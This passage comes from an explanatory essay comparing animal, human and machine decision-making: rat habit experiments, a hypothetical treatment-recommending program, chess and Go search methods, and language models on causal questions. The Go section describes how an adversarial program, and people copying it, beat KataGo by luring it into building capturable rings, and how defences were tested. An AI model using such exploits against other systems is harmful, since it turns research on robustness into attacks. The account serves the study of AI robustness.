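To explain this, Perez and Dickinson propose that an animal remembers how much it pressed and how much food it got in each of several recent periods, and that its pressing is more goal-directed when the two are more strongly correlated. On an interval schedule, the correlation is weak. A rat that always presses at the same rate also has trouble detecting the correlation, because it never finds out what happens if it presses less. The ward program that always recommends withholding treatment has a similar problem, since it gets no new data on treated patients.

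Experience with alternatives seems to help keep behavior goal-directed. Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on interval schedules with two levers that earned different foods. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation even when the test offered only one lever, whereas rats that had trained with one lever and got the second food free did not. A rat with two levers presumably spends time away from each one, and so learns what happens when it doesn't press it.

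The amount of training alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a rat has formed a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule and, after at least 100 sessions, still pressed less if they had just drunk alcohol, although individual rats changed in different directions over time. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found the reverse of the usual order on an interval schedule: rats were insensitive to devaluation after 2 or 8 sessions but sensitive after 16.

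### Seeing an event and producing it

Devaluation and degradation experiments test actions whose results the animal has already experienced. Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, asked whether rats can also predict the results of an action they have never tried, by distinguishing an event they observe from one they produce. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare this reasoning to hearing a doorbell, which is good evidence of a visitor unless you have just pressed the button yourself.

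In the first experiment, a signal, such as a light, came before a tone 24 times and before sugar water another 24 times. If rats treat the light as a common cause of the tone and the sugar water, hearing the tone should make them expect sugar water. The experimenters then put a lever in the chamber. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone, while others heard the tone at the same moments without doing anything. A rat that produced the tone has no reason to infer that the light caused it, so it should check the feeder less often than one that only heard it. For comparison, a noise had come at the same time as sugar water during training. Since the noise signalled food directly, it shouldn't matter whether a rat produced it or just heard it.

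As the causal account predicted, the rats put their noses into the feeder less often when they had produced the tone than when they only heard it, and their responses to the noise showed no such difference. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that the rats had made causal inferences that current theories of association couldn't explain.

The evidence was fairly thin, however. Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann (2006), in *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats*, report that only 23 of the 32 rats remained in the analysis after exclusions and equipment failures. The key result, that producing the sound mattered more for the tone than for the noise, only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). A second experiment added a causal chain, in which the tone came before the light and the light before food. Producing the tone should then lead to food just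 as hearing it does, and these rats checked the feeder about equally in both cases. But they checked it rather little overall, which left less room for a difference to appear.

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, offered a simpler explanation, that a rat may visit the feeder less because it is still busy with the lever it has just pressed. They repeated two of the experiments, recorded lever presses during the sounds, and found that rats visited the feeder less in conditions where they pressed more. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour*, add that this repetition did not reproduce the crucial result, because producing the sound also reduced feeder visits in the comparison conditions, where the causal account predicts no reduction. They acknowledge that a 2008 study by Blaisdell's group supports the opposite conclusion.

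Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, found a further problem when they taught rats in advance that the lever could produce the sound. This training should have made it easier for a rat to attribute the sound to the lever and stop expecting food. Instead, pressing the lever no longer affected how the rats responded to the sound.

Bowers and Timberlake reproduced the basic effect with 20 rats but rejected both explanations. They recorded behaviour continuously and found that rats visited the feeder unusually often in the ten seconds before they pressed the lever. After pressing, these rats kept handling the lever and moved around the chamber at least as much as the others, which is odd if they had stopped expecting food. Being busy with the lever doesn't explain the pattern either, because one model of that idea fitted best if a press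 delayed the rat by 14 seconds, although the feeder was within reach. Bowers and Timberlake instead treat visiting the feeder and grabbing the lever as successive steps in a hungry rat's search for food, so a tone that comes only with a press always reaches the rat at the same step. They also point out that the light stayed off during the test, so a rat that treated the light as the cause should have expected no food, whether or not its own press produced the tone.

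In *Beyond the Information (Not) Given* (2024), Gasalla, Figueroa and colleagues brought together researchers from both sides to study a related question: whether rats distinguish between the absence of food and a lack of information about it, as when a metal cover hides the feeder. An associative explanation fitted the results, but a revised causal model could also account for them.

It is therefore still unclear whether rats reason about interventions they have never made. There is much stronger evidence that they know what their own presses produce, but this knowledge may not require a causal model. In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, rats could produce a harmless sound, which the experimenters then paired with something unpleasant. The rats avoided producing the sound unless the experimenters had since devalued the unpleasant event. The paper concludes that associations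 between events close together in time can be enough for this sort of choice.

### Repetition and planning in people

Researchers often describe goal-directed control in terms of reinforcement learning. Perez and Dickinson explain that a "model-based" learner stores where each action leads and what each resulting state is worth, and searches this model to choose an action. A "model-free" learner stores only a score for each action, based on past rewards. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011 to separate these two ways of choosing in people.

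The participant first chooses between two pictures, A and B. Picture A leads to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30%, while B does the opposite. On either screen, she chooses between two more pictures, each of which pays money with a probability that slowly changes. Suppose she chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. She will pick A again if she repeats choices that paid off, but if she plans, she will switch to B because it is more likely to lead back to the blue screen.

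| Result after choosing A | Repeating what paid off favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Red screen (usual), win | A | A |
| Red screen (usual), no win | B | B |
| Blue screen (unusual), win | A | B |
| Blue screen (unusual), no win | B | A |

Daw and colleagues found that a win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of this effect depended on whether that choice had led to the usual screen. They concluded that people combine repetition and planning, in proportions that differ from person to person.

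Later work questioned whether the task separates habit from planning cleanly. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a learner can imitate planning with habits that use the last result as a cue, such as "after a win on the blue screen, choose B". This is a particular concern with animals, because they often practise the task for many sessions. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare described the opposite error in 2020, in which people who plan with a mistaken idea of how the task works can appear to be partly repeating past choices. When Feher da Silva and Hare gave participants fuller instructions, almost all the evidence pointed to planning.

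Researchers have also found it difficult to produce habits in people through long training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five attempts between 2011 and 2016, using tasks modelled on the experiments with rodents. Participants learned simple responses that earned a reward or avoided something unpleasant. The experimenters then made the outcome matter less and tested the responses without feedback. More training did not reliably produce more habitual behaviour in any of the five experiments.

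Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. A participant who has eaten a lot of a snack may keep working for it simply because she still wants more.

People do act out of habit outside the laboratory. Nelson cites a diary study in which someone who meant to get the car out stopped on the back porch to put on boots and a gardening jacket. A short experiment may be a poor substitute for years of repeating the same routine.

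### Applying the tests to the ward program

The person in the porch wanted the car and knew how to get it, but putting on the jacket did not help them get it. The same creature can therefore act from causal knowledge in one case and from habit in another, so Heyes and Dickinson's criteria for agency apply to particular behaviours as well as to whole systems. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* similarly argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", meaning that they can have reasons for acting in certain contexts without a general ability to reason. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, even a single behaviour can be mixed, because habit and goal-directed control add together to determine how much a rat presses a lever. People also act from habit, so a definition of agency that required causal knowledge behind everything a system does would exclude them.

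*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* reports a version of the devaluation test on a simulated agent. The agent learned to leave through the left exit, and the researchers then moved its goal to the right exit. The more training it had before the change, the more its first moves afterwards followed the old habit.

To test the ward program in the same way, suppose the ward has two drugs. Of 100 patients who took drug A, 70 recovered, but 30 of those 70 lost some hearing. Of 100 who took drug B, 60 recovered, all with normal hearing. The program recommends A. The hospital then stops counting recoveries with hearing loss as successes. If the program has stored only the totals, 70 and 60, it will keep recommending A until enough new results come in, like a rat pressing a lever out of habit. If it has stored the two kinds of recovery separately, it can recalculate the scores as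 40 and 60 and switch to B before the next patient arrives.

A program that only extrapolates can therefore pass the devaluation test. It needs a separate record of each result and a current value for it, but no information about whether the drugs caused the results. It would switch just as quickly if the doctors had given drug A mainly to the healthiest patients.

The result of the degradation test depends more on how the program collects its data. The test resembles Kenton and colleagues' check on whether an action still matters, and it gives the same results. The re-ranking program fails, while the version that discards old records and gives its lower-ranked option to a random tenth of patients passes.

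The question that Blaisdell and colleagues tested in rats shows the program's limits most directly. The original program has only the 54% recovery rate of the patients the doctors chose to treat, so it can predict recovery after the doctors' decisions but not after its own. A program that learned by assigning treatment by coin toss has only the 70% recovery rate, so it would overestimate recovery among the patients the doctors chose.

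## How people and machines search for a good move

The ward program has two options and can examine both. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about as many replies, so looking three moves ahead for each side means nearly two billion lines of play. Each further pair of moves multiplies that number by more than a thousand. Every player, human or machine, therefore has to ignore almost all of these lines. Board games are useful for comparing how people and machines narrow the search, because researchers can count the positions a program examines and record what a person says, looks at and plays.

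### Minimax, pruning and a scoring rule

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a method called minimax. Minimax assumes that the program will always pick the move that is best for itself and that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program.

Suppose the program can play A or B. If it plays A, the opponent has two replies, leading to positions worth 3 and 5 to the program. The opponent would choose the first, so A is worth 3. The program then looks at B and finds that the first reply leads to a position worth 2. It can stop there, because the opponent could choose that reply, which makes B worth at most 2 and therefore worse than A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the program's choice. If the program happens to try the strongest moves first, pruning reduces the two billion lines to about 86,000.

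The numbers 3, 5 and 2 come from a scoring rule, which the program uses because it can rarely search to the end of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the rule in Stockfish, a program of the same type that won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish turned a position into a list of features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. People designed the features and set the weights partly by hand.

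Such a score can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If the program's queen has just taken a pawn and the opponent is about to take the queen, the program appears to be a pawn ahead. Stockfish therefore plays out the captures before it scores the position. It also uses riskier shortcuts, including one based on the assumption that passing the turn would be worse than making a move. This is nearly always true in chess, but not in the few positions where every move makes the player's position worse.

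### AlphaZero's guided search

DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the hand-made scoring rule with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's final result. DeepMind gave the program only the rules, and it learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves.

To choose a move, AlphaZero runs many simulations from the current position. In each one, it follows moves it has already examined until it reaches a new position. The network estimates the result from there, and the program adds that estimate to the running average of every move along the path. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

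Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and "total visits" counts the simulations for all the moves in that position. The constant c controls how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and there have been 9 visits. The first move has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.2 and 8 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.2 × 3/9 = 0.57. The second has a Q of 0.40, a P of 0.7 and 1 visit, so it scores 0.40 + 0.7 × 3/2 = 1.45. The program explores the second move, although its average is lower, because the network rates it highly and it has had only one visit. If the second move's average then settles at 0.35, the program goes back to the first move once the second has had 12 visits. When the simulations end, the program can play the move with the most visits.

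The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the move probabilities limit the breadth of the search and the estimated results limit its depth. After each game, the program adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates move closer to the actual result. The improved probabilities and estimates then make later searches better.

Silver and colleagues ran a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The programs ran on very different hardware, so the result can't be attributed to their methods alone. Stockfish's developers have since added a neural network to its scoring rule, and it is now stronger than Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. *How Reasoning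 Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's April 2026 rating as 3652 and Leela's as 3444.

### An exact model of every move

Both kinds of program work out what would happen if they made a move, rather than looking up what usually followed that move in past games. The rules of chess determine exactly how each move changes the board, regardless of who makes it or why, so the program has a perfect model of its interventions. No unrecorded variable can confound the effect of a move the way severity confounded the effect of treatment on the ward.

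A player who copied the moves with the best record in a database would be extrapolating a pattern instead. Strong players sacrifice a piece mainly when they have calculated that it wins, so sacrifices have a good record. Someone who relied on that record and sacrificed a piece in every game would soon lose.

However, the exact model covers only the board. To predict the opponent's replies, AlphaZero assumes that the opponent plays as it would. It estimates the result at the end of each line of play from patterns in its own past games. So AlphaZero combines an exact causal model with a great deal of pattern extrapolation, and it can fail when the extrapolation is wrong.

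### What chess players look at

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the classic study of human chess thinking in 1946. He showed players unfamiliar positions and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. On one position, five grandmasters each mentioned about 35 moves on average, and five weaker experts about 31. Both groups looked just under seven half-moves ahead at most (a half-move is one move by one player), but the grandmasters chose better moves. De Groot also noticed that players kept returning to the same first move and following it a little further each time, which he called progressive deepening.

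If grandmasters don't search much more than experts, their advantage may lie in what they notice. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each one from memory. The master placed about 16 of roughly 25 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner. His advantage evidently came from recognising familiar groups of pieces rather than from a better memory in general. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows about 50,000 such groups.

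This experiment had only three players, and it tested how well they remembered positions, not how they chose moves. In 1996, Simon and Fernand Gobet pooled later studies and found that strong players do remember random positions slightly better than weaker players, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. De Groot's finding about search has held up less well. In 2004, Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet used more complicated positions that required long calculation, and found that stronger players searched more widely and more deeply.

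### How planning depth grows with practice

Chess is so complicated that it is hard to estimate planning depth from a player's moves. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. Even this game has far too many positions to search completely. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which uses the same game, estimates that it has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

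Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and it sometimes omits a feature. It explores the most promising sequence of moves first and drops moves that look much worse than the best one. The researchers checked the model against people's choices, response times and eye movements. They estimated that more expert players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and on a mobile app. Experts also remembered the features of a board more accurately, so people seem to improve in both search and recognition.

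The fitted numbers are much larger than de Groot's. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reuses the model and reports that, for practised players, it expanded its search an average of 636 times, to a depth of about five. People may examine many positions too quickly to mention them, or the model may take more steps than people do to reach the same choices. This model describes expert play after hours of practice. For people new to a game, the paper proposes one with a simpler scoring rule and a shallower search.

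People adjust how far they plan, too. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. The researchers compared each person's first attempt, until they first turned back, with the behaviour of planners of each depth. At all eight levels, most attempts best matched the planner with the minimum depth the problem required.

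### Working back from a goal and stopping early

Chess programs mostly search forwards from the present position. Allen Newell and Simon found that people solving puzzles often work from the goal instead. With J. C. Shaw, they built this method, called means-ends analysis, into a program, the General Problem Solver, in the late 1950s. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal.

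Newell and Simon's example is a parent taking a child to nursery school. The parent needs to reduce the distance to the school, and driving would do that, but the car has a flat battery. A garage can fit a new one, so the parent telephones the garage, without considering the hundreds of other actions available. The method depends on rough causal knowledge of which actions change which things. It works badly when the solution requires a step away from the goal. In puzzles about ferrying travellers across a river, people tend to get stuck when they have to bring two passengers back.

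Simon also proposed a rule for when to stop searching. Someone selling a house can't see every future offer, so she may decide to take the first one above £300,000. Simon called this satisficing, which means setting a standard, examining options one at a time and taking the first that meets it. If one offer in five is high enough, she will wait for five offers on average, however many buyers there are. She can lower her standard after a long run of poor offers or raise it after several good ones.

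Machines can also satisfice. In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon described a chess program that could accept the first move whose value passed a set level. Later programs usually search until their time runs out, since another second of search takes very little computing power, whereas people find further thought slow and tiring.

### When ignoring information helps

Simon presented satisficing as a way to cope with limited time and knowledge. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the stronger claim that people can choose more accurately by ignoring information they already have.

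His main example is take-the-best. To judge which of two German cities is larger, someone using it might start with the most reliable cue, such as whether either has a team in the top football league. If only one does, she picks that city and considers nothing else. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule on 20 data sets, on subjects from school drop-out rates to the fertility of fish. They compared it with linear regression, which weighs all the cues. On the data used to fit them, regression got 77% right and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best got 71% right and regression 68%. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, and regression 7.7.

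The explanation is that a method's error on new cases has two parts it can do something about:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes on average because its assumptions are too simple. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the chance details of a particular sample. Noise is the error that no method can remove.

Suppose the ward tries a new drug on four patients. The drug's true recovery rate is 0.7, and the average for all the ward's drugs is 0.6. If the doctors estimate the new drug's rate from the four patients, their estimate is unbiased but has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3/4 = 0.0525. If they assume the average of 0.6 instead, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is zero. Assuming the average gives a smaller expected squared error until the ward has treated 21 patients with the new drug.

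Critics reply that the doctors should give the evidence a little weight. Weighting the four patients at 16% and the old average at 84% gives an expected error of about 0.0084, lower than using either alone. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love similarly showed that take-the-best is an extreme case of a statistical method that can give weaker cues anything from full weight to none, and that settings between the extremes usually predicted best. Gigerenzer's side can answer that nobody could pick exactly 16% without already knowing the drug's true rate. A crude rule can be a sensible choice when good settings are hard to find.

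Most people may not actually use such rules, since simple heuristics were the best fit for only 13% of participants in Forst and Glöckner's experiment. Take-the-best also has the same main problem as the ward program, because it ranks cues by how well they predicted in the past. This problem matters less in Gigerenzer's favourite cases, such as forecasting flu from only the latest figures, because the forecaster doesn't intervene.

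### Dreyfus on seeing the promising move

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human and machine search differ in kind. He cited one of Newell and Simon's transcripts, in which a chess player remarks that an opposing rook is undefended and only then begins to calculate. Dreyfus called the calculation "counting out" and the step before it "zeroing in". He argued that programs only counted out, and that no list of rules could reproduce the way an experienced player sees at once which part of the board matters.

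Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers read to him at about one a second. The sums should have left him little capacity for calculation, yet he more than held his own. One player is weak evidence, but the result agrees with Chase and Simon's account of recognition. Simon, unlike Dreyfus, thought recognition was a large store of patterns, which a computer could also hold.

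Deep Blue won by counting out moves on an enormous scale, so its victory did not settle the matter. AlphaZero is stronger evidence against Dreyfus's contrast. Its network proposes promising moves before the search begins, and no programmer wrote the rules for choosing them. Silver and colleagues call its selective search arguably more "human-like". AlphaZero still examines millions of positions in a minute, but it can find a plausible move without doing so.

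Learned networks can also recognise features of a position that are hard to find by calculating moves. In a chess fortress, the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can never break. A program that relies on material and searches 20 moves ahead may still score the position as a large advantage for the stronger side, because that side still has more material after those 20 moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network choosing the only move that reaches a fortress and evaluating the position as a draw.

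Dreyfus was therefore wrong that machines could not zero in on good moves, though he was right that programmers would not achieve this by writing rules. He also argued that people see what is relevant because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world. Success at a board game with fixed rules and a clear winner is little evidence for or against this claim.

### Strong chess without explicit search

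A network that can propose good moves may be able to play without any search. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to score every legal move in every position, which gave 15 billion scores. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The best network played the move with the highest predicted score and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

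However, the network learned from the results of Stockfish's search, and scoring the moves took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. The word "amortized" in the title means that the planning is done once, for training, and the network reuses it in every later game. Similarly, a doctor who follows a guideline benefits from trials that other people ran.

Leela Chess Zero's networks reach a similar level after learning from self-play with search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of them, BT4, which plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. In a small test, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

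These results could mean that strong chess needs only pattern recognition, or that the network carries out something like a search inside its fixed calculation.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this by changing values inside an earlier Leela network. They chose tactical puzzles with a single best line, which are hard to solve without considering later moves. They then altered each position slightly so that the line no longer worked, ran the network on both versions, and copied the internal values for one square from the altered run into the original one. Replacing the values for squares on which later moves land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice, which would be surprising if the network didn't use those moves. Disabling particular connections that carry information between these squares also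 affected its choice. A simple classifier could identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal values 92% of the time.

This is good evidence that the network represents and uses future moves, but weaker evidence that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found signs that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

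*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the correct move appears partway through the network's calculation but isn't its final answer. The paper repeats the tests for look-ahead on these puzzles and concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead. A person makes much the same mistake when they calculate a sacrifice correctly but play a safe developing move out of habit.

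### How strange play beats strong Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learns from self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

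The adversary learned to coax KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured how the adversary did as KataGo ran more simulations before each move:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% |
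| 4,096 | About 96% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo already plays better than any human. Running 10 million can take over an hour per move on good home equipment. The adversary nevertheless plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to win. The method also works on other strong Go programs. In August 2026, Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described much the same approach in a livestream. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that a person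 can win by pretending to be hopeless at Go and playing messy moves that the program follows until it collapses. He believes he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this then.

KataGo has an exact model of what every move does, but it can still lose because the learned network that guides its search misjudges some positions. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer reported that several similar programs misjudged the same positions. He suggested that their networks had learned to judge whether a group is safe by passing information from each point to its neighbours, and that this local method fails when the group forms a ring. RobertJasiek, who started the thread, asked how anyone could know that. The developer admitted that he had no proof, but he had edited many positions one stone at a time and watched the network's predictions. The large error appeared when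 he closed the ring, but not when he made other changes, such as altering whether the stones inside it would survive.

Search can correct the network's error only if it reaches the capture, and the selection rule can prevent that. Suppose the network gives a vital move a probability of 0.0001, the move's Q starts at 0, and another move appears to be worth 0.95. With c at 1, the search will not try the vital move until √(total visits) reaches about 9,500, which takes about 90 million simulations. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks, suggests that something like this may happen.

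*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways to repair the fault. KataGo's developer had already begun training it on ring positions, and the improved program never lost to the original adversary. But a retrained adversary, using a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations a move. The researchers then trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of its games at the same level of search. Finally, they used a transformer instead of the type of network that KataGo's developer had blamed for the fault. A transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, but this one lost 78% of games to an adversary retrained against it.

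The last result suggests that the developer's explanation is at least incomplete. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself rarely sees a player build toward a ring, so it never has to learn how to judge one. Facing an opponent who does build one is a distributional shift, like the change in the ward's untreated patients, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Human players found the variations of the attack about equally easy to defend against, but each new variation defeated a program that had trained on the others. People apparently learn as a general fact that rings can be captured too.

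People also have blind spots. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players a position that allowed a familiar checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Many found the familiar solution and missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first solution.

An unusual move can upset a human expert's preparation too. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone advantage. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and he had five hours. The third move of the first game surprised him, and 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) quotes him as saying he wanted to start again because all his preparation was already useless. He lost that game. In the second, he chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board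 early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he won by four and a half points. He won the deciding game by eleven and a half points, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

Pelrine and others beat KataGo before Shin did, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat it. Shin was given a head start and protected it with strong conventional play. Pelrine won even after giving KataGo a head start, by steering the game into positions that its training had not covered.

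### Human and machine search compared

| | Person | Minimax program | AlphaZero-type program | Network without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options examined | Tens of moves by spoken report, hundreds by one fitted model | About 70 million positions a second (Stockfish in 2017) | About 80,000 positions a second | One position, though the network may represent later moves |
| Source of guidance | Familiar patterns, goals and rules of thumb | A scoring rule, hand-made in older programs | A network trained on self-play | A network trained on the results of search |
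| When it stops | When a move seems good enough, or time runs out | At a set time or depth | At a set time or number of simulations | After one fixed calculation |
| If the rules change | Can use the new rule at once, with old habits | Calculates correctly once somebody edits the rules, with old scores | Same, but with an old network | Usually needs new training |

The four differ most clearly in the last row. Suppose a tournament abolishes castling, the move that shelters the king behind its pawns. A programmer can delete castling from Deep Blue's list of legal moves, and every line the program examines will then follow the new rules. But its scoring rule may still treat a king in the centre as a temporary problem, because the people who set the weights assumed that the king could castle.

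AlphaZero's search would adapt in the same way, but its network learned all its estimates from games with castling. When DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied this rule and eight other variants in 2020, they trained a new network for each. A network without search has no list of legal moves to edit. A programmer can block castling from outside, but this doesn't adjust the network's other preferences to the new rule.

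*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found that a network that plays chess without searching ahead usually chose legal moves, even in positions very unlike those it had learned from. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, the network adapted to some extent but played worse than programs that search.

A chess player who is told that castling is banned can start working out what follows, for instance that she should move her king to safety one square at a time. Her calculations will be right, but her sense of which positions look comfortable comes from the old game, and Chase and Simon's master shows how much of a strong player's skill can depend on familiar arrangements. A player who isn't told about the change and has to discover the rules by trying moves faces a harder problem, because she can't calculate the consequences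 of a move until she has found out what it does.

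## Whether people and language models answer causal questions from patterns

Someone guessing whether her dinner will still be warm in ten minutes has to rely on what she knows about food and stoves. She can't check her guess against exact rules the way a chess player can check a hunch about a position. Language models answer the same sort of question, although they learned about stoves mostly from text.

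Learning from text can make a system look better at causal questions than it is. Suppose somebody runs the coin-toss trial on the first ward and publishes the result. A model trained on the report can give the right answer, that treating everyone would raise recovery to 70%, just by repeating the report. The same model might still recommend withholding the treatment at a hospital nobody has written about if it had only that hospital's misleading totals.

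### The causal parrots dispute

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-4 on causal questions. Given pairs such as altitude and temperature, it correctly identified which was the cause 97% of the time. It also answered 92% of a set of counterfactual questions correctly, about 20 percentage points more than earlier systems. They thought such models could do some of the work of setting up a causal analysis, though they also reported failures that were hard to predict.

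Matej Zečević and colleagues argued the same year that language models are "causal parrots". People write down many facts about causes, so a model that extends patterns in text will often produce true statements about causes. It doesn't follow that the model could work out a causal fact that nobody had written down. More high scores on familiar facts can't refute this charge, because a causal parrot could get them too.

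The counterfactual test was also easy. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that each question typically gives one premise and asks what would have happened without it. Real cases often involve several interacting events, some of them unobserved. They also describe early GPT models that identified causes where there were none, possibly because writers mark causal links with words like "therefore" but seldom mention that two events were unrelated.

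### Soup on the table

Critics who call a model a parrot usually assume that people do something better. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this by giving the same 433 everyday questions to people and to 46 language models dating from 2019 to 2026. Each question describes a short scene with a gap and offers two ways to fill it, so guessing would give a score of 50%. The 142 participants, who took the test in January 2025, scored 71%. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), scored 90% and 87%.

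In one scene, soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on. Nearly everyone says that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder whether or not the stove is on, but people and models often say that it gets warmer. The mistake largely disappears when the question is reversed. When people are told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they correctly infer that the soup was on the table.

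The type of food or container matters too. 79% of people answered correctly when coffee was on the table, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. People were about twice as likely to think an empty teapot would wet the table if knocked over as to think an empty jar would. A causal model of heating should give the same answer for coffee and stew, and one of spilling should give the same answer for an empty teapot and an empty jar.

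In many of their errors, people expected an effect that wouldn't happen. They were right 92% of the time when an action changed an object's state and 79% of the time when it didn't. Early GPT models showed a similar tendency to report causes where there were none.

Google's Gemma 4 12B, from 2026, was the model that most resembled people. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, its confidence in the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. It was right only 61% of the time, so it resembled people partly because it made the same mistakes. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 resembled people less because they avoided many of those mistakes.

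To test whether carelessness explained the human errors, Studdiford and Lupyan recruited a second group of 70 people (49, according to the paper's methods section) and repeated the questions each person had got wrong. Getting a question wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by about 3.8. Some participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers, which they would be unlikely to have done if they had just pressed the wrong key.

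### Which parts of the network produce human-like answers

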